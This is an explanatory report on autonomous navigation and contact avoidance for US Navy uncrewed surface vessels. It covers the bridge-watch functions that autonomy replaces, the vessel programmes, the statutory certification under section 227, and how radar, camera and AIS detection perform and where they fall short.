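# Autonomous navigation and contact avoidance on uncrewed naval ships: why they are critical and how their safety is assured

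## Uncrewed naval ships and the work of the bridge watch

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a ship or boat that sails with nobody aboard. Software or a remote operator steers it, or the two take turns. Navies want USVs for long, monotonous patrols and for waters where a crew would be in danger. USVs can also cost less than crewed ships because designers can leave out the spaces and equipment that people need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a background paper for the US Congress. Most of the public record comes from the US Navy's programmes, and the Navy keeps the word "unmanned" in its official names.

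A USV shares the sea with tankers, ferries, fishing boats and yachts, whose crews may not know that nobody is aboard it. On a crewed warship, a small team on the bridge, the compartment from which officers direct the ship, keeps it clear of this traffic day and night. On a USV, autonomy software and remote operators share the same work. The software turns sensor data and mission orders into course and speed commands.

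Ships at sea follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). In many encounters between two ships, these rules make one the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other the stand-on vessel, which should hold its course and speed. This arrangement works only if each side can predict what the other will do.

### What the watch does, and what takes its place

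One officer runs the bridge of a US warship under way. According to the Navy training text *The Officer of the Deck*, the captain puts this watch officer in charge of the ship, and the officer reports directly to the captain on its safe navigation. Almost everyone else on watch gives that officer information.

In peacetime a ship normally posts three lookouts, one each to port, starboard and astern, according to the U.S. Navy's *Lookout Training Handbook* (2005). A lookout scanning the surface moves the binoculars across a sector in steps of five degrees, pausing about five seconds at each, then searches back with the naked eye. Each sighting goes to the officer of the deck and to the combat information center, the compartment where sailors combine radar and other data. The lookout reports what the object is, its bearing and range, and its target angle, which shows roughly which way the other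 vessel is heading. The Navy tells lookouts to report even a hunch without delay, so that others can look too. Designers of detection software face the same choice about uncertain sightings when they set a detection threshold, since the ship will react to wave crests if the threshold is low and may miss a skiff if it is high.

The watch then has to plot what it sights. The U.S. Navy's organisation manual, *OPNAVINST 3120.32D* (2012), divides this job between two officers. The navigator keeps an accurate plot of the ship's own position and advises a safe course if the ship is running into danger. The officer in charge of the combat information center ensures that its staff keep a complete plot of surface contacts, which are vessels or objects detected near the ship. With a plot, the watch can estimate the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if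 neither changes course or speed, and the time left until then (TCPA).

The officer of the deck judges from all this whether a risk of collision exists, decides which vessel should give way, and orders the rudder and engines accordingly. The officer can also radio the other ship or sound a signal. Captains write standing orders that state when to wake them, typically when a contact will pass within a set distance, and whenever the officer is in doubt.

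| Task | On a crewed warship | On an uncrewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lookout | Lookouts search by eye and ear; operators watch the radar | Cameras, radar and receivers for other ships' identification broadcasts feed software that detects and classifies objects |
| Fixing the ship's position | The navigator's team plots it from satellite, visual and other fixes | Navigation software combines satellite positions, motion sensors and charts |
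| Plotting contacts | The combat information center and the bridge keep plots | Tracking software merges sensor reports into one set of tracks |
| Judging risk | The officer of the deck weighs CPA, TCPA, the rules and experience | Software predicts paths and compares them with safety distances and coded versions of the rules |
| Manoeuvring | The officer gives orders; a helmsman carries them out | A planning program picks a course and speed; an autopilot sets rudder and engines |
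| Calling the captain | The officer telephones, as standing orders require | The software alerts a remote operator; without a link it follows a preset fallback |

The last two columns of the table match less closely than they appear to. On a crewed bridge, the lookout, the plotters, the navigator and the officer of the deck each form a view of the same contact, and any of them can catch another's mistake. On an uncrewed ship, several software functions may depend on one set of sensor data, so that an early error carries through to every later function. "In doubt" is also a hard instruction to program. An officer can feel uneasy about a contact without being able to say why, whereas a program raises an alarm only under conditions that somebody has specified or that it has learned to recognise.

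The lookout handbook calls the trained human eye "far superior to the most sophisticated equipment". That line was meant to motivate sailors in 2005, and cameras and image recognition have improved greatly since. Another of the handbook's reasons for posting lookouts still applies. Warships sometimes switch off their radar and radios so that an enemy cannot find them, a practice called emission control, and a crewed ship then depends on its lookouts' eyes. A USV under the same restriction must rely on cameras and other sensors that transmit nothing, and it can no longer report to its operator.

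### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

A ship with no crew aboard can be controlled in three broad ways. Under remote control, an operator ashore or on another ship gives the steering and engine orders over a data link. Under supervised autonomy, the software navigates and avoids contacts while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the software stands the entire watch within its orders, without human monitoring.

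Civil shipping distinguishes more finely between levels of human control. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes control rooms on land with modes ranging from passive monitoring to active remote control. In tactical control, which lies between these, the operator influences the route or speed, but the automated system still handles the ship. In direct control, the operator overrides the system's decisions, and the operator and system have to coordinate the handover.

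A degree of autonomy describes how a ship is operating at a given time more than it describes the ship itself. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set out four degrees, from a crewed ship with some automation to a fully autonomous one, and noted that a vessel could operate at more than one during a single voyage. An uncrewed ship might leave harbour under remote control, pass through coastal traffic with a supervisor watching every contact, and cross the open ocean with someone checking in occasionally. If the link fails there, or the commander orders radio silence, the ship becomes fully autonomous, even if nobody planned for it. Software meant for supervised use therefore also has to be good enough to run unsupervised for as long as those periods may last.

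Designers specify in advance the traffic, weather, waters and communications conditions in which the software may control the ship. These conditions form its operating envelope. Civil terms differ slightly. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of AI hazard detection for ships, follows the civil code for autonomous ships in using "operational design domain" for the conditions of a single function and "operational envelope" for the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. The study also requires that a human be able to override the navigation system at all times, which is not always possible when a warship is keeping radio silence.

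### The American vessels

The smallest craft are boats such as the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which is about 16 feet (5 metres) long. The Navy uses it to test sensors, other payloads and ways of operating, and awarded a production contract in July 2024, according to the U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025). In March 2025 crews launched several GARCs from ships under way. The Corsair, built by Saronic, is 24 feet long.

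Sea Hunter and its successor Seahawk are small ships, both trimarans with a slim main hull and an outrigger on each side. Sea Hunter began as an experiment in following submarines without a crew. Seahawk displaces 145 long tons fully loaded, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). Its builder, Leidos, kept the earlier hull form but reworked the machinery to run for months without a crew or routine maintenance. Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy took delivery in 2021, and its main purpose was to carry surveillance equipment and a submarine-tracking sonar, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026).

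The Overlord ships are larger, up to about 200 feet (60 metres) long. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started the project to develop a large USV. The first two ships, Ranger and Nomad, were converted commercial offshore vessels. They still had room for people, so a crew could ride along during tests and take over.

Defiant has no such room. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, had it built under a programme called No Manning Required Ship. DARPA's *NOMARS At-sea Demo* (2025) describes a ship 180 feet long, weighing 240 metric tons without cargo or fuel, and designed to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. It has no passageways and is only as wide as it must be to fit its largest piece of hardware. Defiant reached the Pacific in September 2025 to begin a long trial of endurance and reliability.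 Uncrewed ships also needed a new method of refuelling. In a test announced in December 2024, Ranger received a fuel probe from another Overlord ship, Mariner, with no human help on the receiving side. Defiant's design means that nobody can ride along as a safety watch to notice what the software and the remote operator miss.

Other navies have started with different designs. Ukraine has attacked Russian warships in the Black Sea with boats that operators guide remotely to their targets, such as the Magura V5, which is roughly 5.5 metres long. The Australian government announced plans in February 2024 for six large "optionally crewed" ships, which would each have 32 missile cells and could still carry a human watch.

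### From two programmes to a marketplace

Until 2025 the US Navy planned to buy two kinds of large USV. The Large Unmanned Surface Vessel was meant mainly to carry missiles for crewed ships, and the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) mainly to carry sensors and electronic equipment. Congress doubted, for both programmes, that the engines would survive an ocean crossing untended and that the autonomy technology was mature, and it attached conditions to any purchase.

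Progress was slow for reasons beyond the technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Navy had worked on robotic and autonomous systems for decades with limited success in turning them into acquisition programmes. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) attributes this to turnover among senior leaders, shifting priorities, and a budget process in which uncrewed craft compete with traditional ships for money. It also criticises fixing all requirements at the outset, citing the large USV as an example. GAO finished its audit work in March 2025, so its criticism applies to the Navy before the changes that followed.

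The Navy then merged the two programmes into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). In July 2025 it asked industry for designs that could carry weapons or sensors in standard containers, emphasising commercial construction and quick delivery. The same type of ship could then carry weapons on one mission and scout on another.

The Navy cancelled MASC soon after its first competition, in favour of an "MUSV Family of Systems". Gassler and Trinque (2026) explained the decision to a Senate subcommittee in April 2026, in their testimony *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*. Rebecca Gassler then headed the Navy's buying of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque directed surface warfare on the Navy staff. They argued that private companies had invested enough, and the technology had matured enough, for the Navy to stop paying for prototypes and choose from working vessels. A company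 that passes a demonstration at sea can receive a production or service contract without a further competition. Companies therefore do much of the development, including that of the autonomy software, before the Navy commits itself to an order, and the Navy's choice depends heavily on what the demonstration tests.

The U.S. Navy picked seven companies on 29 May (U.S. Navy, 2026). Four months later it ordered 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million apiece (Harper, 2026, *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*). The first should arrive before the end of September 2027. According to company figures in MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026), Saronic's Marauder is as long as Defiant, has a range of up to 5,400 nautical miles and can carry 150 metric tons of payload.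 *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Navy Times, 2026) reported that the Navy had only four medium vessels in mid-2026 and hoped for 30 by 2030.

### Deployment at the end of 2026

On 14 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, announced that the carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts had deployed with a medium USV, bound for the Middle East. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Imagine having more guns out there." The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it was, but it is very probably Seahawk. Leidos said on 8 September that Seahawk was operating with the group, and that month the Navy published pictures of the destroyer Chafee practising refuelling with it. The Navy has not released Seahawk's configuration, so it is not known whether the vessel now carries any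 guns. Cao gave the departure date as 8 October, but Naval Today and Vincent put the carrier's departure in late September.

Cao called the deployment a first. More precisely, according to The Maritime Executive, it was the first time a deployed carrier group had taken along a USV too big to stow on a ship. Smaller USVs were already in use. Saildrone Voyagers, which sail mainly by wind, watched for drug smugglers in the Caribbean and the Pacific in January 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the Navy used a Corsair to rescue the two crew members of a helicopter that came down in the Strait of Hormuz.

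Unlike a boat on a short trip, a medium USV sailing with a carrier must keep pace for weeks, cross shipping lanes at night, and stay clear of both merchant traffic and the warships around it. According to Leidos, the manufacturer, Seahawk can follow the COLREGs, steer around designated keep-out zones, switch to another communications path if the main one fails, and hold its track without GPS. This list does not show how reliably Seahawk performs these functions. Vincent, Naval Today and The Maritime Executive do not report how often a human has had to take control of Seahawk on this voyage, or from which ship anyone is supervising it.

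## What makes navigation and contact avoidance a critical subsystem

US law has listed navigation and contact avoidance among the critical subsystems of large and medium uncrewed surface vessels since January 2021. The list is in section 227 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, which requires the Secretary of the Navy to certify the state of these subsystems to Congress at least 30 days before using research and development money to award a contract for such a ship.

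### The list in section 227

AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), an archive copy of the enacted text, lists seven "critical mission, hull, mechanical, and electrical subsystems". One is "autonomous vessel navigation, vessel control, contact management, and contact avoidance". The others are command, communications and surveillance systems; communications security; main engines; electrical generation and distribution; military payloads; and any other subsystem identified as critical by the Senior Technical Authority, the Navy official responsible for technical judgements on a class of ships.

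The navigation entry covers four functions that the bridge watch performs on a crewed ship: navigating, steering, keeping one consistent picture of nearby vessels (contact management) and manoeuvring to stay clear of them (contact avoidance). Because it covers all four, the Navy could hardly certify it just by showing that a ship can follow a planned route across an empty sea.

The Secretary makes the certification together with the Senior Technical Authority. Each critical subsystem must have been demonstrated in "vessel-representative form, fit, and function", and must either meet the Defense Department's threshold requirements for that class of ship or have a plan for reaching them. The phrase comes from hardware, where a representative engine is of the same type as the ship's engine and has the same mountings and fuel supply. For software, the nearest equivalent would be the same version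 running on the same computers with the same sensors. Section 227 does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a demonstration still counts after a large software update.

The Secretary must also certify that the contract serves research aims that further testing on land could not meet, and must send the committees an independent technical risk assessment. The committees receive the papers and have 30 days to object, but Congress does not vote on any of this.

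A separate clause bars the Navy from fitting an offensive weapon to a large or medium USV until 30 days after the Secretary of Defense certifies that the vessel will comply with the law of armed conflict and is the most appropriate surface vessel for the task.

### From the Senate draft to the final text

Section 227 began as section 237 of the Senate's bill. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) has the same entry on navigation and contact avoidance but sets stricter conditions. It covers four types of craft, including two undersea vehicles that negotiators from the two chambers later removed. It also requires every critical subsystem to have already reached its threshold performance. The final text instead accepts a "maturation plan" describing how the subsystem will reach that performance before the ship becomes a program of record (an established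 acquisition programme).

This second change could matter a great deal for contact avoidance. The draft would have made the Navy show the software performing at the required level before signing a contract, but the law as passed lets it sign with a description of how the software will improve. There is a fair argument for the looser rule, since developers need ships to take avoidance software to sea, which is partly how they learn how it behaves. The White House budget office argued along these lines in a September 2020 letter, which called money for prototypes critical "to reduce risk and conduct integration and testing" (quoted in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*, a paper for Congress by O'Rourke, 2021).

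The final text also moved responsibility for the certification to the Secretary of the Navy, whose department is buying the ship. The Senate draft had given it to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who works outside the Navy. The final text is stronger in other respects. The committees receive the whole risk assessment and the Senior Technical Authority's recommendations, whereas the draft promised only the Under Secretary's findings. The rule is also no longer limited to a single year's funding.

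| Requirement | Senate draft, June 2020 | Law from January 2021 | Law since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines and electrical power | Two different engines and two different generators, 1,080 hours each on land | One representative system of each kind, 720 hours on land | 720 hours on land or at sea, before delivery |
| Other critical systems, before the programme's next phase | Final test results in a realistic environment | Test results for systems that the Senior Technical Authority designates | No longer in this law |
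| Listed critical subsystems, including contact avoidance | Demonstration and threshold performance; four types of craft | Demonstration, plus threshold performance or a plan; two types of ship | Apparently unchanged |

### Why Congress tested the engines first

The first two rows of the table concern section 122 of the same 2021 act, which barred the Navy from awarding a detailed design or construction contract until the programme had passed Milestone B, the formal approval to enter the next phase of acquisition. Before that approval, a propulsion system and an electrical system had to run for 720 hours (30 days) without any maintenance or repair. The Senate had wanted 1,080 hours (45 days). Its committee's report mentioned 30 days, so the extra 15 days were presumably a margin.

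The Navy wanted medium and large USVs to operate for at least 30 days without anyone working on the machinery. In a report reprinted by O'Rourke, the Senate Armed Services Committee said it knew of no uncrewed vessel of that size or complexity that had done so. The Strategic Capabilities Office's prototypes, with only about a quarter of the large USV's planned tonnage, had operated continuously for two to three days. The committee complained that the Navy's plan assumed that "several unproven or nonexistent subsystems will rapidly materialize".

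The committee's spending proposals followed the same priorities. It recommended denying all $464 million the Navy had requested for medium and large USVs and putting $200 million into the underlying technology instead. Of that, $70 million would go to qualifying engines and generators and $45 million to autonomy, possibly by converting existing vessels.

The House Armed Services Committee found the Navy "overly focused on the hull" and wanted the autonomy technology to mature before anyone built a new ship around it. It proposed spending $45 million to convert two Expeditionary Fast Transports, an existing class of crewed ship, for autonomous operation. This approach is more persuasive for contact avoidance because the software could encounter real traffic with a crew ready to take over. The House bill would also have required a command system with autonomous detection, mature enough that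 a prototype had worked in realistic conditions, but negotiators dropped that requirement.

Section 122 extended beyond machinery, but less directly than section 227. It required test results for the critical systems that the Senior Technical Authority designates under section 8669b of title 10, the part of the federal code that governs the armed forces. Under the U.S. Code (2019), the authority must designate critical hull, mechanical, electrical, propulsion and combat systems, including those for "key operational mission areas". According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §8669b*, a summary of the statute, the Navy must then confirm that it has tested these systems, as prototypes or identical parts, in realistic conditions. The designation clause does not mention navigation, so the authority could treat contact avoidance as part of a key mission area but did not have to, whereas section 227 lists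 it by name.

The Navy completed its 720-hour engine tests in December 2024. The tests addressed the committee's concern about machinery but provide little evidence about collision risk, because the engines ran on a test stand with no other vessels to avoid.

### The repeal of December 2025

The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and its section 122 repeals section 122 of the 2021 act. According to the Congressional Research Service, which reprints the text, the 720-hour demonstration survives as a term that every construction contract must include. The builder may now carry it out at sea as well as on land, and it must succeed before the Navy accepts delivery, whereas previously it had to succeed before the Navy could award the contract. Until then the Navy may advance no more than 80 per cent in contract financing payments, or 90 per cent to a small business. The new section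 requires a demonstration on "any of" the propulsion and electrical systems, which could be read to mean that demonstrating one of the two is enough.

The requirement for test results on other critical systems before Milestone B disappeared with the old section. Seapower's *HASC Marks National Defense Authorization Bill* describes the House committee's change to the engine rule as a way "to increase industrial base participation", meaning to let more companies compete. The committee's version would also have exempted USVs from the Senior Technical Authority requirement. That exemption seems not to have become law in that form, since the later text that PolicyRisk summarises still counts uncrewed craft among the Navy's classes of vessel.

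Section 227 appears to remain in force, because the repeal covers only the old section 122 and section 227 has no expiry date. However, it applies only to contracts that draw on the Navy's research, development, test and evaluation account, so a ship bought entirely with procurement money falls outside it. It also covers only the two types of ship that the Navy was planning in 2020. Lawyers could have argued over whether MASC was one of them, but its replacement, the MUSV Family of Systems, uses the statute's term. Whether section 227 governed the September 2026 order for 30 vessels therefore depends on which account paid for them.

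The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would require the Navy to ensure that USVs can operate autonomously when communications, positioning, navigation and timing are degraded or unavailable. Before accepting a USV, the Secretary would also have to certify that the Navy has worked out how it will use the ship. Williams (2026) reported in *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* that the draft would push Navy leaders to develop a clear strategy. Congress was still working on the act in December 2026.

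The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill printed on 8 December and not yet law, contains a section with the same title as the May provision, "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". None of the section headings in its procurement and research titles refers to section 227. If the May wording is kept, the new duty would apply alongside the 2021 list and make contact avoidance harder, because a ship that keeps going without a link or satellite positions has to stay clear of traffic by itself.

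### Crew spaces and the Navy's own software

Section 130 of the fiscal 2026 act also affects whether people or machines keep watch. It forbids the Navy to contract for the first version of MASC, called Block 0, until the Secretary certifies that the ships will be purpose-built to operate without human support systems. An earlier draft by the House Armed Services Committee required only that the ships be designed primarily for autonomous operation. The Navy's July 2025 solicitation had listed accommodation for eight people for up to 14 days as desirable, though at the lowest of three priority levels.

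Like Defiant, such a ship has no room for a safety crew on its early voyages. Section 130 names MASC Block 0, and the Navy has cancelled MASC, so it is unclear whether the section's wording applies to the ships now on order.

Section 233 concerns two pieces of Navy-developed software, the "autonomy baseline manager" and the "common control system". According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 233*, the Navy may not spend money on developing, buying or operating either for a proposed USV programme until it has sent Congress the software's original and current schedules and costs, and all test reports. The Navy must compare the software's performance with industry's alternatives and include an unaltered market assessment by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that deals with commercial technology companies. It must also show that its software is adding capabilities at a pace and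 quality that match or exceed industry's. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, must validate that the programme meets operational needs.

Section 233 applies these conditions only to the Navy's own software, not to commercial autonomy software. The conditions also compare the software with competing products. This helps the Navy avoid paying for an inferior product, but it is a poor way to establish safety, because even the best software on the market may not be safe enough for a busy strait.

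### What the Navy asked industry to deliver

The MASC solicitation gives the fullest public statement of what the Navy wanted from contact avoidance. Under the heading "Autonomous maneuver", the Navy asked for a vessel that can safely avoid hazards and other vessels by itself, including in low visibility and when it is not allowed to transmit on radar or radio. Its manoeuvres should comply with the COLREGs, and it should classify contacts by itself as those rules require. If it loses communications with its control station, it should be able to continue the mission safely.

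These conditions are demanding in combination because cameras detect little in fog and the ship cannot use its radar under emission control. The solicitation calls for safe avoidance in each condition but does not specify whether they may coincide, although they eventually will at sea.

The Navy listed autonomous manoeuvre as one of five "highly desired" attributes, alongside a building time of less than 18 months and unobstructed access to the payload. The solicitation set thresholds for payload, range and speed. The basic version had to carry two 40-foot containers of 36.3 metric tons each, and to cover 2,500 nautical miles at no less than 25 knots in moderately rough seas with a lighter load. The solicitation gave no figure for contact avoidance, such as a minimum passing distance, a density of traffic that the ship must handle or a tolerable error rate. Bidders did have to state how far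 they had verified their performance claims, whether on the water, in simulation or by connecting real equipment to simulated surroundings.

Under section 227, the Secretary must certify whether a subsystem meets the "applicable" threshold requirements. The Navy has published no threshold figure for avoiding other ships, though it may have set one in unpublished documents. If it has not, section 227 is weaker, because the officials who certify contact avoidance must decide for themselves what standard this legally critical subsystem has to meet.

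### The case for calling it critical

The Senate committee gave no separate reason for including contact avoidance. Its explanation of section 237 focuses on propulsion, electrical distribution and the vessels' military purposes, and the committee worried that the Navy would buy ships that did not work. An independent case for including avoidance depends on three claims: nobody aboard can correct an error, an error can hurt outsiders, and a ship that cannot complete its passage is no use to the Navy.

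Navigation and contact avoidance is critical first because a USV has no crew to notice when it fails. When a radar fails on a crewed ship, somebody notices and posts an extra lookout. On a USV the software has to detect its own failures, and some are hard to detect from within. When an engine stops, the failure is obvious at once and the ship slows down, but a tracker may lose a fishing boat without any sign of a fault while the ship continues at full speed. This is a reason to require at least as much proof for the avoidance software as for the engines, although Congress wrote a number of hours into law only for the machinery.

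The claim has exceptions, because a remote operator can correct some errors. But at 25 knots a ship covers a nautical mile in less than two and a half minutes, and in that time the operator would have to notice the problem, understand it and act. The Navy also wanted one control station to handle several vessels at once, which divides the operator's attention. When the ship is keeping radio silence or has lost its link, the operator cannot correct any errors.

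The danger to others is easier to establish. The War Zone's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* notes that these vessels must be capable of at least some safe autonomous operation in areas "that could be full of other ships". In a 2019 newspaper column that O'Rourke reprints in part, Evan Karlik writes that nearly 100,000 ships pass through the Singapore Strait each year, and that more than 75 collisions or groundings occurred there the previous year. These figures describe ordinary shipping, so they show that such waters are hazardous even with people on watch, but not how well a USV would perform there.

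Larger uncrewed ships can do more damage in a collision. In 2021 the Navy described its medium USV as displacing roughly 500 tons, which would give it a hundred times the kinetic energy of a five-ton boat at the same speed. If it hit a yacht or a small fishing vessel, the smaller vessel would probably be damaged much more than the USV.

Large USVs make the passage from a pier themselves, whereas smaller craft can travel on the deck of a warship. In its budget papers for fiscal 2026, the Navy envisaged deployments lasting weeks and voyages across oceans. A ship that cannot get through coastal traffic by itself would need an escort or a temporary crew, and would lose much of the advantage of being uncrewed. Karlik adds that a rival navy could declare a foreign USV "wayward or unresponsive" in a crowded sea lane and use this as a pretext for towing it away. China's navy had already seized a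 small American underwater glider in December 2016, within sight of the ship handling it, and returned it within the week. Predictable manoeuvring gives a rival less of an excuse to seize a USV, though it may not deter a determined one.

Showing that a ship can complete its passage requires different evidence from showing that it keeps outsiders safe. A ship that stops whenever it detects anything may never hit another vessel, but it will arrive late or not at all. Mission trials alone cannot show that contact avoidance is good enough, because a ship that holds its course too readily may reach its destination on every trial and still be dangerous.

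### Do cheap, expendable boats need less proof?

The obvious objection is that USVs are supposed to be expendable. Testing takes money and time, and if a vessel is cheap and carries nobody, a navy might do better to lose a few than to spend years proving that it will lose none. Delay can also endanger people, because a crewed ship may have to do the dangerous work until the USV arrives. O'Rourke notes that the Navy wanted to move quickly because it saw an urgent need to meet challenges from countries such as China.

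Each vessel is cheap compared with a destroyer, but few owners would call it disposable. At the average price given in Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel* (2026), the ships now on order will cost about $1.2 billion in all. Losses would also not be independent, because if all the ships from one builder run the same software, a flaw in one is likely to be present in the rest.

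The better reply is that the Navy does not bear all of the loss. Suppose a test programme would prevent *n* collisions over the life of a fleet, and each collision would cause an average loss of *V* to the Navy and *H* to everyone else. A navy that considers only its own property will pay up to *n* × *V* for the tests. One that expects to pay compensation will also count part of *H*, though compensation cannot make up for deaths. When everyone's losses are counted, the tests are worth *n* × (*V* + *H*). Making the boat cheaper reduces *V* but not *H*. A $40 million ship and a $1 million boat with the same mass and speed would do the same damage to a ferry, whose passengers have not agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the lower price.

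The objection does hold where *H* is small. An attack boat crossing waters that merchant ships have already left endangers few outsiders, as does a light, slow boat on a closed test range. In wartime, a commander may reasonably accept an attack boat with a poor record of avoiding traffic to keep sailors out of range. Section 227 roughly allows for this by covering only large and medium vessels, which leaves out small boats such as the GARC. But a GARC in a harbour full of kayaks could do more harm than a 500-ton ship in an empty stretch of the Pacific, so the amount of proof should depend on the waters and traffic in the vessel's operating envelope as well as on its size. A medium USV that leaves an American port in peacetime passes through ordinary shipping on its way to any war zone, so it needs the fuller proof for that part of the voyage even if the Navy is prepared to lose it once it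 arrives.

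## Contact management: finding, tracking and identifying other vessels

Before an uncrewed ship can manoeuvre to avoid an object, its software has to detect the object, link repeated detections of it into a track, estimate its course and speed, and classify it.

A ship's software can misperceive another vessel in three ways. It can miss the vessel altogether. It can track the vessel but misjudge its motion, so that a collision course looks like a safe pass. Or it can mistake a trawler with its nets out for an ordinary motor vessel and apply the wrong rule on who gives way. A sharper camera might prevent the first error but would not necessarily prevent the second, so a single accuracy figure for "perception" is a poor guide to safety.

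### What each sensor measures

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. It measures an object's range and bearing directly, by day or night. Cameras give detail and a precise bearing but only a rough idea of distance. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) depends on other ships to broadcast their own identity, position, course and speed by radio. Everything in the table except the information on microphones comes from *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a review of ship sensors.

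| Sensor | What it provides | Main limits | Transmits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-band radar | Long-range detection, even in bad weather | Coarse: resolves 10–30 m in range and 1–2.3° in bearing | Yes |
| X-band radar | Finer detail: 1–15 m and 0.5–1° | Echoes from waves; rain and snow | Yes |
| Visible-light camera | Detailed images | Darkness, haze, rain and glare | No |
| Thermal camera | Images of heat, by day and night | Fewer pixels; heavy rain; warm backgrounds | No |
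| Lidar (laser ranging) | Distance and shape, to within centimetres | Short range; rain, haze and reflections off the water | Yes, light |
| AIS receiver | Identity, size, position, course and speed | Some vessels do not transmit; reports can be false | No |
| Microphones | Whistle signals and their rough direction | Wind and engine noise | No |

Lidar is precise, but its range is too short for avoiding traffic. Car lidar usually reaches 100 or 200 metres, according to *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Chinese system for combining radar, AIS and camera data. A ship at 25 knots covers 200 metres in about 16 seconds, so lidar is more useful for coming alongside a pier.

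AIS can also miss vessels. Software analysing camera images of a harbour in Hamburg often detected more vessels than AIS reported, according to *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025). Some of the extra detections may have been false, but others may have been vessels that sent incomplete AIS data or none.

Sound gets the least attention. The COLREGs require a lookout by hearing as well as by sight, and a ship under way in fog must sound its whistle at intervals. The recent benchmarks discussed below test cameras, radar and AIS, but not whether software can recognise a whistle. When the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office drafted its requirements for the Overlord ships, its *Overlord Program Phase I Demonstration Plan* left the rules on sound, lights and shapes to possible follow-on work.

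The Overlord draft required the ship to detect every craft longer than 7 metres within six nautical miles, in all directions, using at least one sensor besides AIS. A single wide-angle camera cannot do this. The camera in the NavEYE trial spread 1,920 pixels over about 63 degrees, so a 7-metre boat six miles away would appear about one pixel wide. A longer lens would enlarge the boat's image but cover a narrower sector, so the ship would need many cameras or one that keeps turning.

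### Missing a contact

Waves also reflect radar pulses, producing unwanted echoes called sea clutter. A small boat's echo can be weaker than the clutter around it. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026), which proposes a new detector, describes reliably detecting weak targets in clutter as a fundamental challenge.

Lowering a radar tracker's detection threshold can reveal small vessels but also create false tracks, as a trial in Norway's Trondheim Fjord showed in March 2025. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) reports the trial, in which researchers used a radar on shore to track passing traffic and two boats of their own. One boat, the Pioner, was 4.7 metres long, sat low in the water and reflected little of the radar signal. With a high threshold, a standard tracker produced no false tracks but never detected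 the Pioner or a stationary fishing boat. With a low threshold, it found most vessels, including the Pioner, but also produced many short-lived false tracks from clutter.

The researchers' alternative, track-before-detect, accumulates weak echoes over many radar sweeps and accepts a contact only once they move as a vessel would. It established a track on the Pioner about two minutes earlier than the low-threshold tracker, which gave about 2 km of extra range, and it produced only two brief false tracks. It takes more computing time because it processes the whole radar image. The trial lasted about ten minutes, in light to moderate wind, with the radar on a fixed mast. On a rolling ship in heavy seas, the method would have to handle more clutter and a moving antenna.

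Three fishing vessels in the fjord appeared on radar but not in the AIS data. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* notes that international rules require AIS on passenger ships and on cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages. A small working boat may therefore send no AIS signal, and its radar echo may also be weak.

The main difficulty for cameras is that distant vessels look small. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 detection programs on 100,576 images from the waters around Zhoushan in China, most of them taken from a 35-metre supply vessel. It scored the programs by average precision, a mark out of 100 that reflects missed ships, false alarms and badly placed outlines. The best program scored 88.4 on large ships but 56.7 on ships smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, which made up more than a third of the ships in the set. Larger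 input images improve detection but slow it down. They raised one program's score on small ships from 3.7 to 34.5 and cut its speed from 7.9 to 3 images per second.

The best program scored 72.9 in both fog and low light, slightly higher than its 71.9 in normal conditions, and 65.5 in rain. The fog and low-light scores are weak evidence that the program can cope with those conditions, because Liang and colleagues had removed severely blurred images and all images without a visible ship. A ship too obscured for a person to see therefore could not count as a miss.

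Programs that outline obstacles did much worse at night than by day in a contest designed to test their performance at night. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, report that the entrants received colour images, thermal images and lidar data for the same scenes. The winning program's outlines of moving obstacles had an overlap score with the true outlines of 78.8 per cent by day and 35.4 per cent at night. The runner-up's score fell from 70.3 to 7.4 per cent. A thermal camera is evidently not enough, because the software also has to learn when to stop relying on the colour image.

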